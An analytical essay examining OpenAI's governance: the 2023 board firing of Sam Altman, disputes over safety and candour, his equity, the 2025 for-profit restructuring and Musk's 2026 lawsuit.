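The argument depends on OpenAI always choosing to stay in the lead. A company can decide that leading isn't worth the risk, and a nonprofit with no shareholders should find that easier than most. The claim that a fast company has no time to think is also too strong. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, but OpenAI did not release it until March 2023.

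OpenAI had given the final say to directors who were not responsible for releasing products. Less than two months before the firing, Platformer's writer asked Helen Toner on stage whether she would really use the board's power to halt work on AGI, and she demurred. Altman often pointed out that the board could fire him, according to Fortune (2023).

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors showed they were willing to act against its chief executive by firing him. The decision lasted five days because most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. During the talks over his return, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of the AI industry, warned that it was a bad sign if investors could overpower the board so easily.

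This supports Orosz's conclusion, but for a somewhat different reason. He thought a company in a race would never stop to make the judgment, whereas the directors made a judgment but couldn't enforce it. A long slowdown would probably have cost employees and investors more than a change of chief executive, so a board that couldn't replace Altman would have had even more trouble halting a major product.

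The firing was a messy test of self-regulation, though, because the directors did not tell the staff they were acting for safety and gave no example of what Altman had done wrong. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept more support.

The reader who had asked about trust also objected to Orosz's preferred solution, writing that lawmakers who don't fully understand AI and see it as a threat might stifle progress without making anyone safer. Orosz does not seem to have replied, although he had been following the subject. About three weeks earlier, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's sitemap, he had published an issue of The Pulse titled "AI Regulation is Happening – Fast".

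California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on developers of the most advanced AI models. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. The Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

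These laws apply equally to competing companies, as Orosz wanted, so a careful company is at less of a disadvantage. They also partly answer the reader's objection, because publishing a safety framework is unlikely to stifle a company of that size. But such light requirements are much weaker than what Orosz had in mind, since a company could meet them all without slowing down.

### Speed, safety and candour

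On a Changelog podcast, Orosz said the "big argument internally" was whether OpenAI cared more about moving fast or about AI safety. He didn't think its leaders could decide, though they seemed to him to be moving fast.

Many people read the crisis this way at the time. On 20 November, Willison (2023) recommended an article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, which he thought strongly supported the theory that the firing came from deep disagreements over commercial speed and safety. The blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI*, a summary of that weekend's facts, that the board thought Altman was moving too quickly and worrying too little about safety.

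People inside OpenAI probably did have an argument of this kind, but most of those close to the decision have given a different reason for the firing. Emmett Shear had already denied that a specific safety dispute caused it. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the firing for the new board, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that the review had found the old board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI was responding to criticism from Toner and had an incentive to quote the part of the review that helped it most.

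Toner gave her own account on a TED podcast in May 2024, focusing mostly on Altman's candour with the board. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. According to Toner, he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working.

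Her complaint about the safety processes makes the choice between "safety" and "candour" look rather artificial. Directors can't stop dangerous work if they don't know about it, and they rely mostly on executives to tell them. OpenAI's directors could have lost trust in Altman partly because of safety without ever disagreeing with him about a particular product. This would also be consistent with what Shear and WilmerHale said.

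Later evidence mostly supports Toner. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes a book excerpt by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which draws on insiders' accounts to describe the conflicts and accusations behind the firing. The account of Sutskever, Murati and Toner documenting Altman's conduct comes from her reporting. Quartz (2026) reported that Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026 that he had gathered evidence of a pattern of deception. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Former directors testified that they had removed Altman because of his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

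Altman disagrees. He told the court that the cause was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. Brockman blamed interpersonal tensions, and also told Stratechery that he saw no direct causal link between them and ChatGPT's success.

None of these witnesses is neutral. The former directors have a decision to defend, and Sutskever had signed the employee letter asking for Altman's return. But Musk's lawyer could name four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived them, and their testimony fits the reason the board gave on the first day. This testimony is a better basis for explaining the firing than an outsider's impression of an argument about speed. Orosz never said outright that this argument had caused the firing, and at the end of 2023 he still listed the real reason among his open questions.

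### Altman's equity

Altman told a Senate committee in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI", and said he was paid enough for health insurance. Senator John Kennedy replied, "You need a lawyer", according to *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026).

Orosz was referring to this testimony when he said that something was off. The reader who had asked him about profit participation units (PPUs) went further and speculated that Altman stood to receive a large holding, which would explain "the push for rapid commercialization at any cost".

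In May 2026, Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. *Memes on his phone!* calls this his first admission, but Bloomberg's word "confirmed" suggests it may not have been new. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake. Tech Brew reported that Musk's lawyer suggested Altman had misled the Senate. His answer to the Senate was accurate if "equity" means a holding in his own name, but a senator who wanted to know whether he would gain from OpenAI's success would have got the wrong idea.

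Orosz was right that the public account was incomplete, but nothing in this testimony shows that Altman held PPUs. If Toner is right, the board's picture was incomplete too, because Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest and didn't mention the startup fund. But legally owning a fund does not necessarily mean receiving its profits. Without knowing what the Y Combinator interest is worth, we also can't say much about whether it influenced him.

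The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman four days before he testified. It was investigating possible conflicts of interest when nonprofits put money into companies in which their executives or directors may hold a stake. Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate.

Altman's lack of direct equity in OpenAI reduced his influence with the nonprofit board, according to Fortune's 2023 article. A founder with a large block of voting shares can often prevent his own dismissal. Altman could not, though he later got his job back.

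### The 2024 disputes

In The Pulse #94, Orosz called the disputes over exit terms and ChatGPT's voice "new but familiar allegations". He recalled the board's complaint about candour, then wrote that "this time" Altman insisted he knew nothing. This wording suggests that Orosz saw a pattern and doubted the denials.

The complaint about exit terms was well founded. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had signed a non-disparagement agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024). Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the terms should never have been in its documents. In the other dispute, Scarlett Johansson revealed that Altman had been negotiating with her, according to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*. People wanted to know whether OpenAI had intentionally used a voice similar to hers, according to Fortune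 (2024).

Orosz's comparison was reasonable, but it does not tell us much about the firing. The old board complained about what Altman told directors, whereas these disputes concerned how OpenAI treated its employees and an actor. If Altman did not know about the exit terms, they show poor management more than dishonesty. Ignorance is a less convincing defence in Johansson's case, since he had dealt with her himself. Toner gave much more direct evidence on a podcast within a week of Orosz's issue, describing specific occasions on which she said Altman had misled the board.

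### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended nonprofit control. It dropped that part of the plan the following May (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). On 28 October 2025, it completed a compromise. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, this had taken 18 months to negotiate with lawyers, bankers and two state attorneys general. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its founding documents.

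The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared the old and new arrangements. The table combines its comparison with the financial terms Zvi gives in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the company | Safety and security decisions, and who sits on the company's board |
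| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Profits above the limit | 26 percent |

Zvi's complaint is that the nonprofit gave up hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman's answer, when he testified, was that he could never have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. His figure is about right if the nonprofit still holds 26 percent and OpenAI is worth the $850 billion reported in May 2026:

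$850 billion × 0.26 = $221 billion

Both men have a point. Under the old terms, the nonprofit got its share only after investors had reached their limits, so 26 percent is better for it if OpenAI does only moderately well. If OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders hoped, the nonprofit has given up far more than it gained.

The control terms matter more to Orosz's question than the money. OpenAI now seeks profit in most of its decisions, with an exception for safety and security. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the nonprofit can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that the nonprofit's safety committee should be able to halt the release of a model, and that directors can't consider stockholders' financial interests in such decisions.

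On paper, that is a stronger internal check than Orosz expected any leading AI company to have, but the old board's power to fire Altman was also clear on paper. The new terms do not prevent employees from threatening to leave, or another company from offering to hire them all. Altman is now chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he could fire himself, he eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." He also said at the trial that he had agreed to return in 2023 only if the old board left and OpenAI found a new one that "would work with me".

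### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He wanted the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure. His main claim raised part of Orosz's question in legal form, because the court would have had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust and whether the later restructuring violated it.

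The court never decided whether a nonprofit board could control OpenAI. On 18 May 2026, the jury found after about two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The jurors also didn't need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal, though the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

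OpenAI could therefore keep its new structure, but it won because Musk sued too late, and nobody ruled on whether the founders had betrayed the nonprofit. The testimony was more useful for Orosz's question than the verdict. Microsoft's Satya Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, and he could not name any grants or research it had produced. Nadella did not work there and may not have known everything it did. But if he was right, the nonprofit that tried to control OpenAI in 2023 was little more than its six directors.
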